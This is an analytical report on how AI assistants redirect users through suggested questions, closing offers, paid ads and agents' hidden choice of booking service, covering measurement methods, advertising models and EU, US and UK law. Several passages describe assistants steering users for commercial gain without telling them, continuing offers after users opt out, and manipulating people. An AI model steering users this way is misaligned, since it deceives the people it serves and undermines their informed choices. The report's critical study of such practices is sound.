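OpenAI continued with both apps and advertising after it withdrew the suggestions. Less than two weeks later, on 17 December, it opened ChatGPT to app submissions from outside developers and let users browse apps in a directory. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in mid-January that labelled ads were coming.

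Developers had the opposite complaint. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported at the end of March that ChatGPT's more than 300 app integrations were hard to find. In *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports about 50 users a day and estimates that five million people a week ask ChatGPT something the app could help with. If that estimate is right, the app reaches about one in 14,000 of them. The developer also asks whether ChatGPT has started suggesting apps by itself.

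Frequent app suggestions annoy users and look like ads. But if ChatGPT rarely suggests new apps, its built-in features and the apps people have already connected get nearly all the use, and users may never try a better new app.

### Does an unseen choice redirect the user?

If an agent searches only service A for hotels, the user still makes a request, reads a shortlist and picks a hotel, just as they would have if the agent had searched service B. One could argue that only the agent acted differently and the user just got a different result, and that the user had delegated the decision about where to look, as a customer of a human travel agent does.

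The case for counting an agent's choice of service as redirection, even when the user can't see the choice, seems stronger than the case against. The agent takes a step that the user would otherwise have taken, and the user may end up in a different hotel, for example, because of it. If only visible choices counted, a company could avoid the label by hiding the choice.

Qiu and Mei list tool selection under their third tier, behavioural redirection, but concede that hidden routing by agents "does not map cleanly onto any single tier". In the hotel search, for example, picking A decides which hotels the answer can name, which is a first-tier effect. If A's results stress discounts and B's stress guest reviews, the pick also frames the choice. It determines where the booking takes place too, and if the agent remembers A as the usual service, the pick also affects the next trip.

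It is also less obvious what to compare the agent's choice with. Suppose that people searching for themselves would open A 70% of the time, that an agent nobody has paid would call it 50% of the time, and that payment raises this to 90%. The hotel on A then has these chances of a booking:

| Who searches | Chance that the search uses A | Chance of a booking |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.7 | 0.175 |
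| The agent, without payment | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| The agent, with payment | 0.9 | 0.225 |

The hotel's figure is 0.10 higher with a paid agent than with an unpaid one, and 0.05 higher than when users search for themselves. The first difference is the effect of the payment, and the second is the effect of handing the search to a paid agent. Even an unpaid agent redirects users, since the hotel's figure is 0.05 lower with one than when users search for themselves.

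Whether the user has grounds to object to the agent's choice depends on what they asked for. A user who says "search Expedia" has picked the service themselves, while one who asks for anything decent near the river has left the agent a lot of freedom and may not care which service it picks. But if the user asked for the cheapest room in Lisbon, an agent that searches only one service may not have done the job, and the user can't tell from three plausible hotels whether another site had a cheaper one.

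## Measuring whether a user was redirected

A click log can't show whether a user who followed a suggestion would have taken the same step without it. The usual remedy is to show the suggestion to one large group, withhold it from a similar group, and compare how often each group takes that step.

Suppose a shopping assistant shows 10,000 users a suggested question about a particular hiking boot. Of these, 900 click it, and 180 of those who click buy the boot. Another 340 people ignore the question and buy the boot anyway, which makes 520 purchases in all. In a second group of 10,000, picked at random from the same pool of users, nobody sees the question and 460 people buy the boot. (The numbers are invented.)

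Counting clicks credits the suggestion with 180 purchases. Its incremental effect, the difference it made, is only 520 − 460 = 60.

### The effect per click

Dividing the 60 extra purchases by the 900 clicks gives 6.7 percentage points per clicker. This is correct if the suggestion affects purchases only through clicks. The 9,100 people who ignored it would then have made the same 340 purchases without it. The other 120 purchases in the second group must come from people who would have clicked if they had seen the question:

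| | People who click if they see it (900) | People who ignore it (9,100) | Total purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown | 180 | 340 | 520 |
| Suggestion withheld | 120 | 340 | 460 |

Users who click the suggestion therefore buy 20% of the time, and would have bought 13.3% of the time without it. This means that two thirds of the purchases attributed to the suggestion by counting clicks would have happened anyway.

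The assumption fails if the suggestion affects people who don't click. Someone might read "Is this boot good for wet trails?", conclude that it is, and find the boot through the search box. If 20 of the extra purchases happened this way, clicking would account for only 40, or 4.4 points per clicker. But if the question annoyed people, and those who ignored it made 30 fewer purchases as a result, clicking would have to account for 90, or 10 points per clicker. The total of 60 is right in every case, because it comes from comparing everyone in one group with everyone in the other.

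The total, however, is more affected by chance. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the 60 runs from about 0 to 120, so the result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many users. The 180 is much more precise, but it measures the wrong thing.

### How far clicks can mislead

On Amazon, the gap between how many clicks recommendations receive and how many they cause can be large. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper may well have wanted a hat already and would have searched for one without the recommendation.

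Sharma and colleagues couldn't switch off Amazon's recommendations to measure their effect, so they looked for sudden jumps in visits to one product, such as those after an author's television appearance. If a book gets 1,000 extra visits and 30 of those visitors click through to a recommended book, the recommendation may have caused those 30 visits, or the television appearance may have made people curious about the author's other books. The researchers therefore kept only cases in which direct visits to the recommended product stayed flat, which suggests that interest in it hadn't changed.

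Sharma and colleagues found over 4,000 products with sudden jumps in traffic in the browsing records of 2.1 million people. They estimate that for at least 75% of recommendation clicks, the user would probably have reached the page some other way. The estimate covers page views only, because the records didn't identify purchases, and products with sudden jumps may not be typical. They also cite an experiment on a Latin American shopping site that randomly gave or withheld recommendations for 600,000 users. The recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%, whereas click counts usually put such systems' share of a site's activity at 10% to 30%.

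The share of clicks that redirect the user could be higher or lower for suggested questions in a chat than for recommendations in an online shop. Typing a question takes more effort than clicking through a shop, so more of the clicks may lead to questions the user would not otherwise have asked. But a model that has read the whole conversation may be very good at guessing what the user was about to ask, which would lower the share.

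### Experiments that a platform can run

The company that runs an assistant can measure whether a suggestion redirects users by withholding it at random. It needs to record every time the system would have shown the suggestion, including the times it was withheld. Otherwise the comparison includes thousands of conversations that the suggestion could never have affected. The company also has to track the outcome for both groups, which is difficult if the outcome is a purchase on another company's website. Baidu's and Alibaba's live tests had no group without suggestions.

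Randomising the order of suggestions is less disruptive than withholding them, because every user still gets them all. The system shuffles three suggested questions and records their order. In ordinary logs, the first question gets more clicks partly because it comes first and partly because the system puts its best guess there, and shuffling separates these two effects. However, it measures the effect of a better position, not the effect of being suggested at all. If users would have asked all three questions anyway, the order might change which one they click first without changing where the conversation ends up.

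The four-way test of the Lisbon page separates redirection from framing, but it requires more control over the product. The company has to randomise stored answers and buttons independently, without the model rewriting the text.

In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of a working assistant. They randomly gave 9,586 new users of the Agnes AI platform one of two personas for 18 days, one warm and engaging, the other concise and neutral. Both personas used the same model and offered the same services. Users of the warm persona sent 24.2% more messages and created 12.3% more files than users of the neutral one.

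Li and colleagues also sorted messages by purpose (getting a task done, socialising or exploring a topic) and calculated the probability that a message had the same purpose as the one before. Among people who had arrived to explore a topic, the warm persona raised this probability by 12.8% in the first session. Among those who had come to socialise, it raised the variety of moves between purposes by 11.8%. A difference in tone caused these changes in transition probabilities, so a company can redirect users without changing the interface.

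Entropy measures how varied a user's moves are. It is 0 if all the moves are of the same type and rises as they spread evenly over more types, so four equally common types give 2 bits. It doesn't show where the moves lead, so an assistant that steered half its users into shopping and half into gaming could score the same as one that steered nobody. The warm persona made people write more, so an analysis of consecutive messages may cover slightly different kinds of people in the two groups.

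### Performative power in search

Outsiders can run some of these experiments too. The best-known example concerns search engines, and it began with a definition. Hardt and colleagues proposed in *Performative Power* (2022) to measure a platform's power by how much it can change what its users do:

PP = max over a of (1/N) Σ E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

Here q is one of N searches, z₀ is the outcome with the current page, and zₐ is the outcome if the platform switched to an alternative arrangement a. The outcome might be 1 if the user clicks the first result and 0 otherwise. E is the average over random variation. The formula averages the size of the change across all searches and uses the alternative with the largest average.

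The formula counts changes in either direction, so comparing click rates gives only a lower bound. If an arrangement adds a click in 10% of searches and removes one in another 10%, the click rate stays the same even though the platform has changed the outcome in 20% of searches.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, applied the definition using a browser extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, put the results into a randomly chosen arrangement and revealed them, all in about 40 milliseconds. It stored the arrangement, so repeating the search gave the same order. It could move or hide items but never added any.

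Over five months, 85 people made 45,625 usable clicks, almost all of them on Google. The first result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, its share fell to 24%. When the extension moved it down two places, its share fell by 27 percentage points, a loss of more than half its clicks. On pages with shopping boxes, a one-place drop and the boxes and ads above the result together reduced its clicks by 66%.

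The extension sent data only when somebody clicked, so the data can't show whether a worse order made people give up. The participants were also people the researchers had contacted personally, but the result probably isn't peculiar to them. The European Commission, in its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service, had found an effect of similar size in Britain when a result dropped two places.

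Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that rearranging one search doesn't affect how the person behaves in the next. They kept the changes small partly for this reason. The Commission's experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results. The assumption is much less plausible in a chat, since every message becomes part of the context for the next. An experimenter would have to randomise by conversation or by user, and would get far fewer independent observations from the same number of people.

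### Extensions and donated histories for AI assistants

Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to hide Google's AI Overviews at random. It is technically possible to hide a chat assistant's suggested questions the same way, because an extension can change the page the assistant runs on. *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of environmental awareness, had participants use ChatGPT only in Chrome for seven days, with an extension that could add a side panel to the page.

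Closing offers are harder to hide because the extension can delete "Shall I turn this into a day-by-day plan?" from the screen but not from the transcript that the model reads. The model may later refer to an offer the user never saw. An extension also can't change what a phone app shows or which tool an agent chooses on the company's servers.

Researchers have built several tools for related purposes:

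- *Outer Limits* (2026) replaces posts inside Reddit's own pages. Participants' votes and comments on the invented content stay within the study and never reach Reddit. A chat doesn't allow such a clean separation, because a click on an invented suggestion has to go to the real model to get an answer.
- Spina and Trippas (2026), in *SearchLog*, present an extension for laboratory studies that records clicks, rewritten queries, open tabs and any AI summaries on the page. It would show where people go after reading a summary.
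- *HARP* (2026) gives researchers a chat platform of their own, where they can set the model's instructions, tone and answer length. It also logs pauses and deletions as people type.

If someone types half a question, deletes it and then clicks a suggestion on a different subject, researchers could use the log of deletions to see what that person was about to do, which is otherwise almost impossible to observe. But people on a research platform know they are in a study and usually have a task to finish, so the platform is a poor place to find out who would have left.

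Donated chat histories come from real use, but nobody withheld anything at random. Karnam and colleagues point out that changes in steering can come from updates that users may not notice. Such updates could serve as natural experiments, much like the jumps in visits at Amazon. For instance, researchers could compare conversations from the days before and after OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's teasers in March 2026. This would work only if the update changed little else and people didn't start using ChatGPT for different things in the same week.

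### Counterfactual bots

Researchers can also estimate what a user would otherwise have done by building bots that imitate that user. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used this method to test the claim that YouTube's recommendations push people towards extreme political videos.

Researchers took viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always picked the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picked a random sidebar recommendation, and one picked a random homepage recommendation. The researchers repeated this for 125 histories, with an average of 2.6 runs for each, because YouTube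 doesn't give identical accounts identical recommendations.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and largest for heavy viewers of far-right ones. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate person's viewing, and far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. They stayed on the homepage longer.

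Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' own preferences mostly determine what they watch, but the experiment supports a slightly narrower claim. It compares ordinary YouTube use with following only the recommendations, but doesn't test YouTube without recommendations. The real users had recommendations switched on, so their viewing histories already include any influence those had.

The method is also hard to apply to a chat assistant. A bot can watch the video a person watched next whatever YouTube recommends, but it can't sensibly send the person's next message if the assistant has given a different answer. For example, "Yes, the second one" makes no sense if the new answer lists no options.

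### Simulated users who don't leave

A language model can play the user and respond to whatever the assistant writes, but these simulated users are too willing to continue the conversation. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model read everything so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then classified both the real message and the simulated one.

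For customers who eventually paid, the simulator was close to reality. For those who didn't, it made them sound far more interested:

| Customers who didn't buy | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering the purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |

Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient reduced the average error to about a fifth, but mostly by simulating the eventual buyers as too reluctant. The simulator still couldn't predict who was about to lose interest.

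Chen's results suggest that the error in simulated users' behaviour isn't constant. Straight after a sales pitch, simulated customers were considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. A constant error would cancel when comparing results with and without a suggestion. But a test with simulated users is likely to exaggerate how well a pushy suggestion works, because it underestimates how many people leave. Such a test may still be useful for finding out which suggestions an assistant makes, since that involves no human decision.

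### Why payment per action rewards the wrong steps

Qiu and Mei consider payment per action the closest existing way to price redirection, because the advertiser pays when a user follows the suggested path. Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-action ads inside ChatGPT* reported in May 2026 that some advertisers could pay this way in ChatGPT, only when a user clicked through, signed up or bought something. OpenAI had recently introduced a pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports these actions to OpenAI.

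Paying per purchase is safer for an advertiser than paying for clicks that don't lead to a sale, but the advertiser also pays for purchases that would have happened anyway. At $10 per purchase, the hiking boot company pays $1,800 for the 180 purchases that follow a click. Only 60 purchases are new, so each new purchase costs the company $30.

The price also affects whom the platform will want to reach. Suppose it can show the suggestion to one of two groups of equal size:

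| Group | Purchases after a click | Of these, would have happened anyway | Extra purchases | Platform earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People already comparing boots | 100 | 90 | 10 | $1,000 |
| People planning their first hike | 60 | 10 | 50 | $600 |

The platform earns more from the first group, although the suggestion changes five times as many purchases in the second. This can happen without anyone intending it, because software that learns to maximise paid actions will target people who were already going to buy. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) describes campaigns that direct ads towards clicks likely to end in a purchase or another chosen action. OpenAI still bills these campaigns per click, but the software targets likely buyers rather than people whose minds the ad might change.

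Counting people who saw an ad without clicking doesn't solve the problem. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads gains view through conversions with a fixed 1 day window* (2026) reports that OpenAI now also credits ads with purchases people make within a day of seeing them. OpenAI keeps this figure out of the main total and billing, which seems wise. If all 520 purchases in the example happened within a day, the two counts together would credit the suggestion with all of them, although 460 would have happened without it.

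Advertisers know about this problem. In *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026), the marketing chief of a company that advertises in ChatGPT argues for measuring "lift, not last click", where lift means the ad's incremental effect. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reported that OpenAI had promised third-party measurement, which would counter the impression that it evaluates its own ads. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more measurement tools and partnerships for attribution, which means deciding which ad gets credit for a sale. But an independent firm that counts the same clicks will reach the same 180 unless somebody also withholds the ad from a random group.

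Advertisers could pay for lift directly, at $30 for each extra purchase. The expected bill in the example would still be $1,800, but with the margin of error, the actual bill could plausibly be anywhere from $0 to $3,600, which small advertisers would be unlikely to accept.

It isn't obvious that users should want platforms to be paid for lift, the extra actions their suggestions cause. When advertisers pay per action, a platform can earn money from people who were going to buy the product anyway, which wastes the advertiser's money but doesn't change what those people do. Payment for lift would reward the platform only for changing what people do, so it would have a reason to find the suggestions that redirect them most.

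### What remains difficult

In a conversation with several turns, a suggestion under the first answer changes the second question, which changes the second answer and the suggestions below it. Three suggestions at each of five turns make 243 possible paths, so 10,000 users split evenly would leave about 41 on each. Randomising the rule that generates the suggestions is more practical than comparing individual paths. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* did this with YouTube videos. People chose up to five videos in a row, and after each one they got four options. One system drew mainly on the political side of the last video, and the other offered an equal mix. This method measures the effect of the whole rule, including people's own choices along the way, but doesn't show which step mattered.

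Some effects appear only later. In the Agnes AI experiment, people who had come to socialise returned for 49.4% more sessions with the warm persona, and the effect on the number of sessions grew over the 18 days. Redirection is also harder to measure when an assistant remembers earlier conversations, because withholding suggestions now doesn't erase the influence of earlier ones.

**Privacy.** Connecting a suggestion to a purchase requires following a person from the chat to a shop. OpenAI says its tools let businesses measure their ads without getting conversations or personal details. This protects users, but it prevents an advertiser from checking whether someone had asked for the product before the ad appeared. Powermeter stored the position of each click but no search terms or websites, which was enough to measure the effect of position. In a chat, a researcher needs at least the topic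 of a message to know where the user went next. Software on the user's device could label each message "hotel", "transport" or "other" and send only the label, but some labels would be wrong and nobody could check them afterwards.

**Random variation.** An assistant can answer the same question differently each time, so comparing one answer with another proves very little. Suppose it normally links to a booking service in 40% of its answers, and in 50% when the service pays. If we compare one answer of each kind, there is a 20% chance that only the unpaid answer has the link and a 50% chance that both or neither do. Detecting the change reliably would take nearly 400 answers of each kind. Assigning users at random keeps this variation from biasing the comparison, but it still makes small effects harder to find.

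**The baseline.** As with the Lisbon button, no version of the page is neutral, and the size of the effect depends on the comparison. Suppose the company testing the boot question adds a third group of 10,000 people, who see the question the assistant would have suggested if nobody had paid, and 500 of them buy the boot. The sponsored question then produces 60 more buyers than no question, which is the effect of the suggestion as a whole, but only 20 more than the unpaid question, which is the part due to the payment.

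To measure performative power, researchers choose a set of alternatives and report the largest difference from the current page, so they don't need to find a neutral version. But the result depends on which alternatives they include. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues included only modest changes that Google could easily have made, so their figures are a lower limit on Google's power. A company that wanted to look harmless could include only alternatives that steer people in much the same way as its current page.

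## Disclosure, user control and law

An experiment can show that the Lisbon button adds 54 bookings per thousand users, but it can't show whether showing them the button wronged any of them. The answer above the button was true and balanced, and anyone could have ignored the button.

The main ethical objection concerns autonomy. Qiu and Mei write that this kind of influence operates "not by distorting information, but by channeling behavior". The Lisbon answer contains no biased claim for a sceptical reader to check or discount. Pressing the button feels like the user's own decision, and in a sense it is, but the company influenced which options the user considered, possibly to benefit a booking service.

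One reply, which nudging researchers stress, is that no interface is neutral. People also ask for guidance because they don't want to work everything out themselves, so an assistant that makes a sensible next step easy is doing its job.

The reply is right that some steering is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify any particular steering. For example, some link has to come first, but the company doesn't have to choose the one whose owner paid. People who ask for guidance usually expect the adviser to choose it for their benefit. The objection therefore still applies to how the company picked the suggestion, though not to the fact that it made one.

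### Advice or promotion?

It can be hard to draw the line by whose interest produced a suggestion, as with Qiu and Mei's example of "check reviews before buying". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gives this advice in 60% of conversations about laptops, and in 90% once a review site pays for it. If the payment never removes the advice, 60 of every 90 people who read it would have read it anyway, and the other 30 read it because of the payment. Both groups see the same words, and even the company can't tell which group a given reader is in.

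This makes the advice hard to label. A "sponsored" tag on all 90 answers would cast doubt on advice that most of those people would have received without the payment. Leaving the tag off would hide the payment from the other 30. Qiu and Mei call disclosure "non-local" in such cases, because the commercial influence isn't in any particular words that a company could mark.

The criterion also misses bad suggestions that nobody paid for. An agent that favours one booking service because of how its description is worded can cost the user as much as one that takes a commission.

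Another criterion is whether users would endorse the suggestion if they knew why it was there. Many people wouldn't mind a paid link to a good review site. But to judge a suggestion, they need to know about the alternatives as well as the payment. Someone who learns that service A paid to be suggested, but not that service B had the same room for €20 less, may approve of a choice they would otherwise have rejected.

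Another test is how easily the user can refuse. Users can easily ignore a button, but they can't easily refuse a tool choice that is hidden from them. Counting the clicks needed to refuse can overlook social pressure and curiosity. In the companion-app experiment, people could end the chat by pressing a button, but the teaser kept them talking longer.

None of these criteria is enough alone, but together they handle the review example fairly well. General advice to check reviews is fine even if review sites benefit. A paid link to one site needs a label and should be easy to skip. The worst case is an agent that reads only the paying site's reviews, doesn't tell the user, and buys something the user would have rejected after seeing reviews from other sites.

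### Identification, estimation and contestability

Qiu and Mei consider a commercial intervention trustworthy if it is ethically permissible and meets three practical requirements. Users, auditors or regulators must be able to tell that an intervention happened and which part of the process it affected (identification). The system must allow a comparison with what would have happened without the intervention (influence estimation). Users or auditors must be able to discount, limit, reverse or opt out of its influence (contestability).

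Applied to redirection, the requirements might look like this:

| | Paid button | Closing offer | Agent's choice of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | A label on the button | Records of the system prompt and training | A log of the tools available and the one called |
| Influence estimation | Withhold the button at random | Generate some answers without an offer | Run the same requests without the payment |
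| Contestability | Ignore the button or turn it off | A setting that reliably stops offers | Name another service and search again |

Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee the others. A company can label a button without measuring its effect, or precisely measure the effect of its closing offers without giving users a way to stop them. Some ChatGPT users kept getting such offers after writing instructions against them, so someone also has to check that an opt-out works.

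Steering is harder to contest when an agent keeps a memory. If an agent stores service A as the user's usual choice after one paid search, that preference remains after the payments end. Some agents act on a schedule, so one that checks flight prices every morning could propose a purchase before the user asks for anything. Users would need to be able to inspect and delete stored preferences, and to cancel scheduled tasks.

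### Why a label doesn't fix a hidden choice

A "sponsored" label suits the Lisbon button because users see the label before pressing and the other options are still available. It helps them decide how much weight to give one visible item, but it may have little effect. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels and a warning had no statistically significant effect on choices.

When an agent picks a service, there is nothing on the screen to label. By the time the user sees three hotels, the agent has already left out every hotel on the other services. Marking the three hotels as sponsored would also suggest that the hotels had paid, when in fact the booking service paid.

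In the earlier example, the hotel listed only on the paying service had a 22.5% chance of a booking, and the one listed only on the rival service had a 2.5% chance. If a notice about the payment deters a fifth of the people who would have booked the first hotel, its chance falls to 18%. The second hotel's chance stays at 2.5% unless some of those people search again.

A more useful notice would read "We searched service A, which pays us. We did not search B or C" and include a button to search B and C. The button matters more than the disclosure because it lets users see the options that were left out.

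### European law in force

The broadest EU rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It covers misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a transaction, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it. The directive applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, even from outside the EU, so it covers companies that use an AI assistant to sell or promote things to them.

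Under the directive's general test, a practice is unfair only if it materially distorts consumers' behaviour, meaning that it noticeably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Testing whether the decision would have been different requires a comparison with a baseline, much like the effect measure for the Lisbon button. The requirement that a practice impair informed decisions is probably why a clearly labelled Lisbon button is legal, since it changes what some users do without leaving them less informed.

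Hiding the payment would be riskier. The directive treats concealing a commercial purpose as a misleading omission if it affects people's decisions, and it bans search results that don't disclose payment for a higher ranking. That ban seems to fit well when an assistant takes money to put a hotel first in its shortlist. It fits less well when the assistant is paid to search one booking service and not another, because the payment may not affect the order of the results.

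Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the ban applies only to online platforms and exempts practices already covered by the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it available to the public, such as a marketplace or social network. A chatbot that talks with users privately doesn't obviously qualify. An assistant inside an online marketplace is more likely to be covered, because the marketplace is a platform.

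Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommender systems and any options for changing them. The Act's definition includes any automated system that a platform uses to suggest information, so it could cover suggested questions. But Article 27 also applies only to platforms. And a shopper wouldn't learn from a general explanation in the terms of service why a particular question appeared.

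Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers, which are large companies designated by the European Commission, from ranking their own services above similar ones from rivals. The Act's definition of ranking could cover AI agents, because it includes virtual assistants and applies even if the user sees only one result. But the ban applies only to services that the Commission has listed. The first list, in September 2023, included Google Search but no virtual assistant and nothing from OpenAI.

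The ban grew out of the Google Shopping case. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently in its search results while demoting competing ones. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024, but did not rule that self-preferencing by a dominant company is always illegal. The case is a precedent for treating the arrangement of a page as an abuse, even if everything on the page is accurate. An agent that never contacts a rival excludes it more completely than Google did, but a regulator using the same law would first have to show that the agent's maker is dominant in some market.

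Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems, including assistants, that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that manipulates a suicidal user into not calling a crisis line would be a much stronger case than one that manipulates a user into booking an overpriced hotel room, which is unlikely to count as significant harm.

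These laws leave much ordinary redirection unregulated. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as narrow by design and notes that chatbots face minimal obligations under the AI Act. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) give expert reactions to the new proposal, and Busch, a law professor, says that neither Act regulates AI buying agents.

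### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It isn't law, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. It would apply 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases.

Its effect on redirection would depend on the channel:

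| Kind of redirection | Most relevant article | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading button or suggested question | 10 | Ban |
| Feature that encourages excessive use | 17 | Off switch |
| Paid proposal by a buying agent | 26 | Disclosure and confirmation |
| Unpaid bias in an agent's choice of tool | None specifically | Unclear |

Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, this would close the gap in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, so it would no longer matter whether a chatbot counts as a platform.

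The proposal also lists ten deceptive designs that would always be illegal. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, says they include making the highlighted option seem like the only one. The single Lisbon button would probably be allowed because the user can plainly keep typing, but a chat window that hid the text box behind the button might not be.

**Closing offers.** The proposal could cover closing offers even if nothing is for sale. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out that Article 3(3) treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which they describe as a clarification of existing law. Keeping someone in a conversation could therefore count as influencing a commercial decision, just as persuading them to buy something would.

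Article 17 adds a rule about addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions among the features the rule covers. The main duty is to let users turn these features off. It is unclear whether a single closing offer would count, but the rule seems likely to cover the repeated cliffhangers that some companion apps use.

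**Buying agents.** Article 26 comes closest of these provisions to regulating an agent's choices. It covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. According to Dolejš, this includes software whose user approves every purchase. On first use, people would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only some (such as those above a set price) or let the agent act alone. They could change this setting at any time.

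According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry, an agent's provider would have to disclose any payment it receives for proposing a contract, and any conflict of interest with the merchant. If the provider is paid, the agent would also have to get the consumer's confirmation for that contract, even if the consumer had told it to act alone. For example, an agent funded by subscriptions could book a hotel room without asking, but one that earns a commission on the room would have to ask first.

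This gives companies a reason to avoid commissions, which labels alone don't. It may also leave people who can't afford a subscription with an agent that interrupts them constantly, and they may start approving everything by habit.

The larger weakness is that the user confirms at the end. They can turn down the proposed hotel, but don't know which services the agent never searched. The wording may also not cover a booking service that pays for searches when the hotel is the merchant. A court might treat the service as a merchant too, or find a conflict of interest, but a company could argue that nobody paid it to propose that contract. An agent with an unpaid preference for one service would have nothing to disclose under this rule.

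### The United States and Britain

American law relies more on general principles. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices and has no exception for AI. In 2015, the FTC issued guidance on how this ban applies to native advertising, which resembles the material around it. Under the guidance, people should be able to recognise an ad before they click on it. This principle easily applies to a sponsored question that looks like an ordinary one.

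FTC staff went further in 2023, writing that people should know if an AI system steers them to a website, provider or product because of a commercial relationship. This nearly describes paid redirection and would cover a paid tool choice, but it was a staff post, not a binding rule.

A practice that deceives no one can still be illegal if it is unfair. The FTC must then show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Users can't reasonably avoid a tool choice they never see, so the injury would be the hard part to prove. Losing €5 on a hotel room is trivial for one person, but small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury.

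The FTC has enforced the law against deceptive design, sometimes called dark patterns. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The case concerned obstacles and confusing screens. An assistant that put similar obstacles in front of a cancellation would be subject to the same law, but the case is a much weaker precedent against a helpful button that people can ignore.

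The first state laws on companion chatbots focus on safety. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. These referrals are redirection required by law. Both laws also require reminders that the user is talking to a machine, though California requires recurring reminders only for users the company knows are minors. An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted techniques that encourage engagement, but legislators removed that part.

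Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closer to addressing paid redirection. It requires these chatbots to identify any advertisement in the conversation and disclose the business relationship behind it, and it restricts using what people type to target ads at them. The law doesn't cover a general assistant that someone asks about hotels.

Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* describes a paper by the British competition regulator, which raises concerns about agents that use dark patterns and consumers who delegate decisions they can no longer easily scrutinise. The regulator holds that existing consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system carries out the conduct. Fines can reach 10% of a company's global turnover.

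**Access for outside agents.** People can avoid a shop's own assistant only if the shop lets other agents in. In August 2026, a US appeals court set aside a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. Legal 500 reports that the court, on the evidence before it, treated the user directing the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems under federal computer crime law. The ruling makes it harder for shops to use that law to block agents their customers prefer, though it doesn't settle every dispute. Customers who use an outside agent would still depend on how that agent chooses.

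### What the companies promise

Most company commitments are about answers and visible ads. This table combines positions that Qiu and Mei documented in May 2026 with the Amazon announcement discussed earlier.

| Company | Promise or policy on answers | Policy on what surrounds them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ads don't influence them | Labelled ads below answers for some users of the free and cheapest paid plans |
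| Anthropic | Advertisers don't influence them, and they contain no unrequested product placements | No sponsored links next to conversations |
| Microsoft | Ads stay separate from Copilot's answers | Ads below, with a sentence connecting them to the conversation |
| Google | Existing auction systems select the ads | Ads above, below and in some countries inside AI Overviews |
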